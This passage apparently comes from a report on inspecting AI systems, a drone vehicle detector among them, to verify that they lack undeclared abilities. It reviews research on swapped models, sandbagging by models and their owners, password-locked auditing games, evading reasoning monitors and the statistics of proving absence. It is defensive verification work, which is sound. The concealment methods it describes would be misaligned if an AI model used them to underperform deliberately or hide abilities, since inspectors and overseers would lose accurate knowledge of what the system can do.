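Some unofficial resellers of well-known commercial AI models already appear to make such substitutions. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the replies of 24 model services from these resellers with the known behavior of the advertised models, and 11 failed the check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. They caution that a mismatch is evidence rather than proof of a swap, and that a service that passes once may change later.

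Detection works fairly well when testers have their own copy of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that uses this copy to calculate how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. The method adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which affect all the replies together, and counts the replies that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But in one test setting, it never detected an older release of the same model.

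This method, too, is impossible if the owner refuses to share the weights. Judging by writing style alone is no substitute. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish models from their compressed copies, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They also warn that a seller can recognize likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

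Inspectors can more easily detect that a system has changed since an earlier visit, because they need only its old answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent language models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. The method scored 0.915 overall on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of changed and unchanged models, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed or described a change.

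Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved a score of 0.9 without seeing probabilities. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change in the weights can make it settle on one. If the two answers are equally likely, three replies to one prompt will all match by chance one time in four. With five such prompts, this will happen on every prompt only about one time in a thousand. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 live services. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced the model in one of these services with an entirely different model.

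Inspectors could adapt both methods to System B, although the researchers tried them only on language models. The same photograph should normally give the same confidence scores, so even a small shift suggests something has changed. If the owner rounds the scores, inspectors can look for photographs in which a truck's score barely passes the cutoff for drawing a box. A slight change in the weights might then make the box disappear. A new chip or camera driver could also cause these changes, so they are a reason to ask questions and possibly test again, not proof of a violation.

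An owner that has recorded the reference photographs could store the old answers and replay them. To prevent this, the two sides could lock away one of the tested drones under both their seals. On the next visit, inspectors would compare that drone's scores with a fielded one's on photographs the owner had never seen, so it could not have prepared the answers.

Inspectors also need to choose for themselves which fielded drones to test. Suppose 20 of an owner's 200 drones secretly carry a different network. If inspectors pick 20 drones at random, they have an 89 percent chance of picking at least one that carries it. Signed hashes could eventually replace some of this work, but only if sealed hardware in each drone computes them, because ordinary software could report whatever hash the inspectors expect.

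### A three-day visit to System B

Suppose the owner allows three days and 2,000 photographs. Inspectors may bypass the camera software and read the boxes and scores, but they may not retrain anything. At 30 seconds per photograph, the work takes about 17 hours. They might divide the photographs like this:

| Purpose | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Check vehicle-finding on obsolete trucks in plain view | 100 |
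| Record the scores for 50 reference photographs at the start and end of the visit | 100 |
| Show five reference photographs to each of 20 drones picked at random | 100 |
| Try out wordings and layouts, with 75 boards in each of twelve task families | 900 |
| Run the final test, with 25 new boards in each family | 300 |
| Follow up anything suspicious | 500 |

Each board in the final test offers two vehicles, and the box with the higher score counts as System B's choice. A system that guesses will get 20 or more of 25 boards right about once in 490 attempts. Across twelve families, the chance that at least one reaches 20 by luck is about 2.4 percent. Inspectors could therefore run a second test whenever a family reaches 20.

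Suppose the best family scores only 16, about what the best of twelve would score by guessing. The vehicle-finding results match the owner's figures, and all 20 drones score as expected.

| Inspectors could report | They could not report |
|---|---|
| On these dates, 20 randomly chosen drones gave the same scores as the test unit on five photographs. | Every drone carries the same network and will keep it after the next update. |
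| System B's choice of boxes showed no clear sign of competence in any of the twelve families. | The network cannot read. |
| Blurring by the camera software did not cause the failures. | Refusal, concealment or the box-only output did not cause them. |
| The owner did not allow retraining. | The network would still score near guessing after training on 100 examples per family. |

Before the visit, inspectors should run the same boards on a reference system with a box-only output, because System B's low scores mean little if the reference system fails too.

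A success would have been much easier to report. If one family had reached 20, the inspectors could have repeated the test with some of the 500 spare photographs. A second high score would have been strong evidence of an undeclared ability, provided no person or outside computer had supplied the answers.

The low scores don't show what the network can do after limited retraining. If the owner's claim covers this, the inspectors should record that claim as untested, even if the owner describes the visit as a clearance.

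## When the system or its owner conceals ability

Inspectors would see the same low scores from the three-day visit whether System B could not read or somebody had prepared it to fail. Either a system or its owner can conceal the system's ability on a test, which is called sandbagging. In an inspection between rivals, the main worry is sandbagging by the owner.

### Systems that hold back and owners who make them

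Most evidence that models underperform of their own accord comes from experiments in which researchers gave them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes two such experiments. In one, a prompt told the model to give wrong answers whenever a correct answer might be dangerous. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that they would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model then scored lower, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

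Mahran (2026) describes another experiment in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Researchers told Mistral Large to do its best, but included a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform. The model's scores fell, then recovered when the researchers deleted a phrase about monitoring from its instructions.

To underperform deliberately, a model has to detect that it is being tested and work out what a high score would lead to. A large chatbot might do that, but System B, a compressed network that outputs bounding boxes, probably could not. Its owner, however, knows the date and purpose of the visit and can rehearse it with staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. If the owner's software diverts unusual photographs to an ordinary detector, inspectors who try to retrain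 the system will be retraining that detector instead of the network they meant to test.

Some owners may conceal an ability without meaning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method may only teach the model to stop showing it. If inspectors find a hidden ability in System B, they have therefore disproved the declaration without proving that the owner lied.

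### AISI's auditing game

For the same paper, published in December 2025, AISI and its partners tested whether skilled people could find concealed abilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two of the models concealed abilities that a password would unlock, so the organizers could confirm they were there. The other three concealed nothing, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team had to identify which models were concealing abilities, and on which of five kinds of task: reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking, science questions and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare the models with a weak one that it knew concealed nothing.

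In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal signals. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Verdict in phase one | Verdict in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealed ability on many tasks | Cleared, wrongly | Flagged, correctly |
| Oak | Concealed ability only on hacking tasks | Flagged, correctly | Not flagged, wrongly |
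| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | Flagged, wrongly | Flagged, wrongly |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | Flagged, wrongly | Not flagged, correctly |
| Yew | Honest and weak, padded to look larger | Flagged, wrongly | Flagged, wrongly |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, the only model it would have deployed was Cedar, which imitated a real weaker model so that its mistakes looked genuine. Yew was a copy of the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team expected more from a model of that size and found its failures suspicious. An inspector who expects System A to be a disguised generalist could also mistake a real lack of ability for concealment.

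Training worked much better than reading answers. The blue team took one correct solution to a problem from the test, written by a stronger model, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. This brought Cedar above the scores it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking tasks, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration therefore restored full performance in both concealing models. Oak's password had restored only 13 points, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much Oak had been hiding.

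A jump in score after training does not prove concealment, because models that were not hiding ability sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on science questions and the comparison model's score on some reasoning puzzles by 10 points each. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, which let them repeat the demonstrated game.

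Training on one kind of task did not reliably uncover hidden ability at another. Training on a science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training on examples of other tasks did not raise Oak's. The blue team had correctly flagged Oak in the first phase, after a change of prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points, but it dropped the suspicion when training on other tasks had no effect.

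An inspector testing generality may therefore need a correct example from each of the twelve task families to rule them all out. An example of reading might not reveal arithmetic ability if the owner concealed the two separately, and inspectors won't have examples for abilities missing from their list. The Cedar result is somewhat reassuring, though. An owner who passes off a general model as a vehicle recognizer has to hide nearly everything, as Cedar did, and examples from other tasks overcame Cedar's concealment. It makes sense to start with examples from a few families and see whether performance on the others improves. If it doesn't, the inspectors still need the remaining examples.

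Open-ended work, such as planning a campaign's supplies, may have no agreed correct answer to train on. Taylor and colleagues suggest rewarding good attempts instead, but warn that a model could underperform so consistently that it never produces a good attempt to reward.

Taylor and colleagues list several limits of their study. Abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities that a model hides for its own reasons. Both concealing models came from the same Llama model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. They could not estimate how often such methods succeed, because they had only ten models, including five from a trial game, and one blue team. The scoring rules also rewarded confident accusations, which may have led the blue team to exaggerate its suspicions.

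The red team trained concealment directly into the models, so the game resembles a dishonest owner more than a model that schemes by itself. A state could also train models to defeat tools that read internal signals, which the game's rules prohibited. In the trial game, which used cruder concealment, the blue team caught one of two concealing models in 40 person-hours, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

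Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it is sandbagging. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the game's models and ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters falsely confessed on three questions and one with 8 billion on six, although three other ordinary models made no false confessions.

### Why exact imitation leaves no trace

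Mahran argues that inspectors cannot expose an exact imitation, however skilled they are. For example, inspectors might photograph the same truck and car twice, once beside a board that says "truck" and once beside a board that says "car." The task is to box only the vehicle named on the board.

| Board | System A | A system that reads and shows it | A system that reads and hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
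| "Truck" | Boxes both | Boxes the truck | Boxes both |
| "Car" | Boxes both | Boxes the car | Boxes both |

System A responds to both boards in the same way because the words make no difference to it. A system that can read distinguishes the boards but can still give System A's response to both. Inspectors will then get the same result for both systems from any calculation based on their outputs. This holds for any number of inputs: if a system can distinguish every pair that a weaker one can, some way of responding will match the weaker system on all of them.

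System A cannot fake the ability to read, because if it gives the same response to both boards, at least one answer must be wrong. If it instead chooses a vehicle at random, picking the truck with probability *p*, its chance of being right on both boards is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one in four. Its chance of being right every time shrinks with each repetition.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

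- Each response depends only on the current input. The system keeps no memory between tests, and any random number it uses counts as part of the input.
- The stronger system can actually compute the weaker one's responses. Mahran proves that a suitable way of responding exists, not that anyone can find it or that a system will use it.
- Whoever designs the imitation knows how the weaker system behaves.
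- A system either distinguishes two inputs or does not. Real systems are less clear-cut. Changing the word on a board changes some pixels, so even System A's confidence scores would shift slightly, and a perfect imitator would have to copy those shifts.

The result also applies only to a system that inspectors leave unchanged. Training Cedar on an example altered its weights, so its recovery in the auditing game does not contradict the argument.

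Mahran concludes that behavior alone cannot show that a model lacks an ability unless the tester assumes that the model is cooperating. An inspector would also have to assume that the owner is cooperating. Strange behavior does not prove concealment by itself, because a clumsy imitation of one weak system looks like a genuine example of another. Inspectors first need to know how genuinely narrow systems behave, which they can learn from reference detectors.

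### Abilities that appear only in rare situations

An owner who wants to use a hidden ability needs it to appear at some point, so the system might behave as declared except in a certain rare context. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how easily a test can miss such a context.

Let ε be the chance that one randomly chosen test input falls within that context, and *m* the number of inputs, or queries. A test then contains *m*ε such inputs on average, and the chance that it contains none is

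(1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose ε is one in a thousand. The final test of the three-day visit used 300 boards, so *m*ε is 0.3 and the inspectors would miss the context 74 percent of the time. If all 2,000 photographs of the visit were equally suitable, *m*ε would be 2 and they would still miss it 14 percent of the time. They would need 2,996 test inputs to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the context.

Srivastava's theorem concerns tests in which *m*ε is at most 1/6, or up to 166 inputs in this example. At least five times in six, such a test never touches the context, and the records of a harmless system and a harmful one are then identical. Let δ be the share of inputs in real use that fall within the context, and *L* the difference in average harm between behavior inside and outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any method of estimating the harm in use will then have an average error of at least

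(5/24) × δ × *L*

for one of the two systems. If the context is constant in use and the harm is as great as possible, δ and *L* are both 1, and the error is at least 0.21. The true difference between the two systems is 1.

Choosing each input in light of earlier answers does not help in the worst case. If the inputs that trigger the behavior are scattered unpredictably, the chance of finding any of them in *m* tries is still at most *m*ε. When *m*ε is at most 1/8, the average error is at least 7ε*L*/32. This bound is tiny when ε is tiny, because inputs scattered this way are as rare in use as in testing. To show that behavior common in use can also escape a tester who adapts, Srivastava has to assume that the owner holds a secret key which the tester cannot work out. That proof depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

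Srivastava deliberately studies worst cases and cautions that they do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. The main results also assume that the system acts exactly like a harmless one outside the context. If its behavior differed even slightly there, inspectors would have something to find.

Testers also have some control over ε, because it depends on how they choose their inputs. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Testers who knew this could take half their data from winter roads and raise ε to 0.5. Inspectors of System B could likewise draw inputs from the seasons, terrain and altitudes in which the drone flies. This would expose behavior triggered by an ordinary condition, but not behavior triggered by a secret signal.

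### How good the disguise has to be

Exactly imitating a system that lacks the ability is hard, and crude attempts fail. On a test with two possible answers, a system that gets far fewer than half right must know the right answers to avoid them. Psychologists use such tests to detect people who fake memory problems. A system that guesses is as unlikely to get 5 or fewer of 25 boards right as it is to get 20 or more, so a score that low deserves the same follow-up as a high one.

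But a system can conceal ability without scoring below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform did not fall below chance, but came to favor certain answer positions, such as always choosing the same letter. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found the same pattern in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and warns that a more sophisticated system could also imitate an honest spread of answers. Inspectors should still vary whether the correct vehicle appears on the left or right between photographs, and check whether the system favors one side.

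Another method looks for implausible combinations of right and wrong answers. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong from weak. Take *a* = 2 and an ability of 0. The test taker gets an easy item (*b* = −1) right 88 percent of the time and a hard one (*b* = 1) right 12 percent of the time. Passing the easy item and failing the hard one is about 55 times as likely as the reverse, although both give a score of one out of two.

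Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used such patterns to identify language models they had told to change their behavior on part of a test. The method caught at least 80 percent of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models. They measured how cautiously models respond to harmful requests, not how capable the models are, and they call the sandbagging they detected naive. If a model holds back evenly on every item, its pattern stays plausible, and the tester needs an earlier record of its ability for comparison. Cedar's copy of a real weaker model would probably have passed as well. The method is also harder to apply to System B, because nobody has tested these boards on the dozens of detectors needed to establish which are easy and which are hard.

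With a trusted copy of the system that the owner claims to field, inspectors could detect much smaller differences, as checks for swapped models do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ranks one reply from a suspect service among many from such a copy, according to how likely the copy was to produce each one. The copy typically supplies 100 replies, according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models are the same, the ranks over many questions spread evenly. The test can detect a compressed version of the same model, which suggests that a convincing imitation would have to be very close to the original. The method works for text, and *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which introduced this kind of comparison, leaves other kinds of model to future work. With System B, inspectors could compare boxes and confidence scores directly, but only if the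 owner handed over the detector it claims to use.

If the owner is willing to run a modified copy of the network, small random changes to the weights may disrupt the concealment before they damage the ability. Mahran cites experiments in which this noise raised the scores of models told to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and test. The effect was much weaker in the auditing game. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was concealing ability and 1.04 times on tasks where it performed well, a difference too small to settle a dispute between two governments.

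### What concealment costs the owner

Concealment can damage the system. Even unlocked, Oak scored 8 points lower on some reasoning puzzles than the model it came from. The red team also had to leave out the hacking test for two honest models, because training odd habits into them had lowered their scores by about ten points. Mahran describes another experiment in which most models became worse at sandbagging when they also tried to hide it from a monitor that read their reasoning, and the monitor still caught most attempts.

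These costs are modest for a state with the budget that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes. Such a state may worry more about exposure. Engineers have to build the concealment, and somebody in the field must be able to unlock the ability for it to be useful. Any of these people could talk, and an opponent could capture a drone with the ability switched on. No experiment has measured how strongly such risks would deter a government.

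Unannounced tests make concealment riskier, because the owner has to hide the system's ability at all times. Zhu and colleagues therefore make their test questions look like ordinary traffic. Inspectors can also compare a system's scores when it is told about the test and when it isn't. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with data-analysis questions, which it presents either alone or with a note that they belong to a dangerous-capability test. It also trains models on invented documents in which high scorers lose some of their abilities, so that the note poses a credible threat. A lower score with the note than without it would suggest concealment, even if nobody knows the model's true ability.

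A board showing a sum would reveal the test, so inspectors of System B would need less conspicuous items. They could put an ordinary sign, such as "bus depot," beside parked vehicles on a route the drone already patrols, change the wording between flights, and later ask for the recorded boxes and scores. The owner would have to agree in advance to release flight records without knowing which scenes mattered. The owner could still alter the records unless sealed equipment on the drone had signed them.

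Observing the system in normal use has a further advantage, because the hidden behavior appears there at the rate δ instead of ε. If it appears on one flight in ten, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 29 randomly chosen flights. If it appears on one test input in a thousand, they need 2,996 inputs for the same chance. Observation only works if inspectors can see the relevant flights and recognize what the system is doing. If the owner took System B's computer off the drone and used it to read captured documents in an office, inspectors watching the patrols would see nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that checking the civilian AI products a company offers the public does not reveal the ones it runs in private.

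## What a run of failed tasks proves, in numbers

Suppose System B fails every task, even though inspectors have taken every precaution against faulty boards, weak elicitation and concealment. The inspectors can then calculate how strongly the failures support the owner's declaration. That depends partly on the number of independent failures, but even more on how often a general system would fail the same tasks.

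### A run with no successes

The calculation is simplest when a system can hardly ever succeed by luck. A system guessing between two vehicles is right half the time, so inspectors need a stricter standard. They could return to the parking lot with 32 vans and count a trial as a success only if the system picks the right van on four new boards in a row. A guessing system would succeed about once in a million trials (32⁴ = 1,048,576).

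If a system succeeds in a share *p* of trials, the chance that it fails *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Inspectors look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate. It is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

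| Failures in a row | 95 percent upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 299 failures in a row, inspectors can put the success rate below 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent or higher, they would see such a run at most 5 percent of the time. If the parties agree to tolerate one success, inspectors need 473 trials to reach the same limit.

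The limit applies only to the procedure the inspectors used, with its particular wording, number of worked examples and output stage, and not to the best the system could do. A new output layer, for example, might raise System B's success rate from zero to 90 percent. The medical guide similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before drawing any conclusion from a trial that found none.

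The limit also depends on where the boards came from. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. To make a claim about a whole task family, inspectors need to draw new boards from across that family. If they photographed the same 20 boards 15 times each, they would have 300 failures but learn little about any other board.

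### Fifty task families

Suppose the parties list 50 task families, and the owner declares that System B's success rate is below 1 percent in every one. Inspectors can test this with 299 trials per family, or 14,950 in total. If every trial fails, they can accept the declaration with the same 5 percent risk of error as before.

The inspectors need no correction for testing 50 families, because they accept the declaration only if every family comes out clean. Suppose the declaration is false because System B's success rate in arithmetic is 2 percent. The inspectors will wrongly accept it only if all 299 arithmetic trials fail, and clean results in the other 49 families don't make that any more likely. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) traces this rule to a 1982 paper by Berger and explains that the tester has only one opportunity to make the mistake.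 The rule is often stricter than necessary. If two families are over the limit and their results are independent, the inspectors will wrongly accept the declaration only if both come out clean, which happens at most 0.25 percent of the time. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) makes the same point about experiments with several outcomes.

Inspectors need more trials if they want separate limits for all 50 families to be right at once. Suppose System B succeeds in ten families and fails every trial in the other 40. The declaration is false, but the inspectors still want to report which 40 abilities are probably absent. With 299 trials per family, each limit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. In the worst case, where the true success rate in all 50 families is just above 1 percent, the chance that the system still fails every trial in at least one family is about 92 percent.

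The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the accepted risk by the number of families. The risk for each family is then 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, and the limit becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/*n*), which falls below 1 percent at 688 trials per family, or 34,400 in total. More complicated corrections need fewer trials for some purposes, but *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that, unlike Bonferroni, they don't give a valid limit for every measure regardless of the other results.

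| What the inspectors want to report | Trials per family | Total for 50 families |
|---|---|---|
| "All 50 rates are below 1 percent," or nothing | 299 | 14,950 |
| A separate limit for each family, with all 50 valid together | 688 | 34,400 |

Companies face the same choice when they test product changes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) requires a correction when an improvement on any one measure would count as a success, but not when a change must pass every check that it does no harm.

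The first total grows in proportion to the number of families, as does the *m*/ε² bound of Wu and colleagues. The second grows somewhat faster, because the correction also raises the number of trials per family. Both totals involve less work than they suggest, because inspectors can end a trial at the first wrong van. A system that guesses will usually fail on the first photograph, so 14,950 trials would take about 15,400 photographs. At 30 seconds each, those would take around 129 hours, compared with 17 hours for the three-day visit.

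More families also mean more lucky successes. If a trial required only three correct vans in a row, guessing would succeed once in 32,768 trials, and the chance of at least one lucky success in 14,950 trials would be 37 percent. Requiring four in a row would reduce that chance to 1.4 percent.

In the three-day visit, inspectors were to run a second test if System B got at least 20 of 25 two-vehicle boards right in any family. A guessing system's chance of reaching that mark in at least one family rises from 2.4 percent with twelve families to 9.7 percent with 50. Raising the mark to 21 cuts the chance with 50 families to about 2 percent, but makes it easier to miss a real ability. A system that gets 80 percent of boards right on average will reach 20 in 62 percent of tests, but 21 in only 42 percent. Inspectors would do better to keep the mark at 20 and use 25 new boards to retest any family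 in which the system reaches it. A guessing system has about a one in 4,800 chance of passing both tests in at least one of 50 families.

### Checking the results along the way

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of an ability as a success rate below an agreed threshold. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials, and a sequential test that lets inspectors stop early if the answer is already clear. The sequential test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the ability really is absent. They also provide corrections for testing several abilities at once, including Bonferroni's. When they applied these tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had used too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

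No sequential method can reduce the 299 failures required, however. If inspectors cleared any system that failed 200 times in a row, they would clear a system with a 1 percent success rate 13 percent of the time. Sequential methods shorten tests in which even a system without the ability will sometimes be right, as on the two-vehicle boards.

The method builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. System B's draft claim allowed it to score up to 10 percentage points above guessing, so inspectors might compare a success rate of 50 percent with one of 60 percent. They start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) after each correct answer and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) after each wrong one. If the score reaches 20, they conclude that the system is doing better than guessing. If it falls to 1/20, they conclude that its success rate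 is below 60 percent. The chance of wrongly reaching either conclusion is at most 5 percent.

A system that gets every board right will reach 20 after 17 boards. One that guesses will need about 135 boards on average to be cleared, compared with about 270 in a fixed-length test with similar error rates. Some runs will take much longer than average, so a short visit still needs a maximum number of boards.

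Inspectors cannot get the same benefit by repeating an ordinary significance test after every board and stopping when the result looks significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking this way is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, so with enough boards the inspector would accuse every honest detector.

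Zhou, Vossler and colleagues compare a valid running score to a gambler's money. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, whichever bets they choose and whenever they stop. Auditors can therefore choose each new item based on earlier answers. In some experiments, auditors using this approach reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. They were looking for groups of inputs on which a system does badly, but inspectors can use the same method to look for hidden skills by swapping successes and failures.

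A clean audit of this kind proves that a system has no weak spot only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that exists. Inspectors of System B can't assume that their boards would eventually reveal any hidden skill, so they need to find out how often their procedure detects a general system.

### How much a failure should change anyone's mind

Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial of the inspectors' procedure succeeds on a general system, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds on a narrow one, which would be a false alarm. A general system fails *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *q*₁)^*n*, and a narrow one with probability (1 − *q*₀)^*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the failures:

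[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Inspectors multiply their pre-test odds that the system is general by this ratio to get their post-test odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of one half halves them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this formula to measure the evidence from tests for harmful behavior and expresses the result in bits, where each bit halves the odds. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. The examples below use Kaur's illustrative rates, not measurements from real tests.

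| Procedure | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Trials | Evidence from failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.38 bits |
| Search by a skilled team that rarely raises false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits |
| Search by a team that often raises false alarms | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits |
| Search that succeeds equally often on both kinds of system | 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 0 bits |

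Matching one search by the skilled team would take about 4,400 prompts from the fixed list, so a more discriminating procedure can provide far more evidence than a longer one. The procedure in the last row exposes 90 percent of general systems but also flags 90 percent of narrow ones, so a failure is equally likely for both and provides no evidence.

In the skilled team's rows, a trial is a whole search, which Kaur calls a campaign. An expert who shows a system 100 boards, choosing each one based on the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, a different operator must start again without having seen the first operator's results. Kaur thinks the most likely way for testers to misuse the formula in their favor is to count each step as a separate trial.

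Kaur also distinguishes the claim that a system rarely succeeds under a given procedure, which failures can support, from the claim that it is incapable under any procedure. People often confuse the two. Suppose a capable system would show its ability on only one input in 100,000. It would fail all 520 inputs in a random sample 99.5 percent of the time, and an incapable system would always fail them all. Observing 520 failures therefore multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 0.995, which hardly changes them. By contrast, a success that inspectors can reproduce, from a procedure with a 1 percent chance of a false positive, multiplies those odds by 100.

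Kaur's claim that failures leave the odds almost unchanged, however many trials there are, is true only if the capable system's success rate can be arbitrarily low. If that rate is one success in 100,000 inputs, 100,000 failures would cut the odds by nearly two thirds. The parties can avoid this problem by naming the kinds of general system they are worried about, such as compressed vision-language models small enough for a drone. Inspectors can then measure how often their procedure detects such systems.

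### Measuring the two rates

Inspectors estimate *q*₁ by putting many known generalists through the entire procedure and counting how many they expose. They estimate *q*₀ the same way, using detectors trained from scratch. The team running the tests should not know which reference system is which, because its expectations could affect how hard it searches.

Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with a known ability but almost never report how often their tests reveal it. The false alarm rate is harder to establish, since testers need systems that lack the ability. If they know only that *q*₀ is at most 0.2, they should use 0.2 in the formula, which gives the lowest value for the evidence.

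Correlated trials make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 300 boards use only 30 designs, with ten wordings of each, a system that fails one wording will probably fail the other nine. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent trials they are equivalent to.

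The correlation can be very high. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for variants of the same school math problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. In the second case, intervals meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 51 percent of the time.

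With Qiu's figure, the design effect for the 300 boards is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66, so they count as about 39 independent trials. The upper limit on the success rate rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent. Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the formula for zero successes gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produces about 45 questions, and the correlation among them is about 0.9, so the benchmark's thousands of questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Repeating the same item can help even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge the same answers ten times each. On one set of items, the ten judgments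 were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and they estimated that no number of repeats could raise this above two.

When a system fails every task, inspectors can't measure how correlated the results are, because every result is the same. They have to estimate the correlation from reference systems that succeed on some boards. Qiu's results on a set of software tasks are encouraging. Data from ten earlier AI systems predicted, to within 3 percent, how much the choice of tasks would affect a typical new system's score, except when all the tasks came from a single source.

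An unrepresentative reference system can distort the conclusion as much as correlated trials can. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. A test looks more accurate when researchers try it on obvious cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of hospital patients with clear infections and unrelated controls, the test detects 97 percent of infections and correctly clears 97 percent of people without one. In the general population, the figures are 72 and 92 percent. A negative result therefore divides the odds of infection by 32 on the hospital figures (0.97/0.03), but by only 3.3 on the population figures (0.92/0.28).

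Inspectors would make the hospital study's mistake if their known generalists were all large, lightly compressed models. Their boards might identify almost all of these and still miss a small model that a contractor had compressed heavily. A reference system that doesn't try to hide its ability also gives too high a value of *q*₁ for a system whose owner tries to hide its ability. As Kaur points out, the formula then overstates how much evidence the failures provide.

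### The odds for System B

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose inspectors prepare 40 known generalists of various sizes, each compressed and converted like System B, and 40 detectors trained from scratch. They test all 80 systems with boards. For each system not identified as a generalist by that test, they then attach a new output layer and train it.

| Result | Known generalists | Known detectors |
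|---|---|---|
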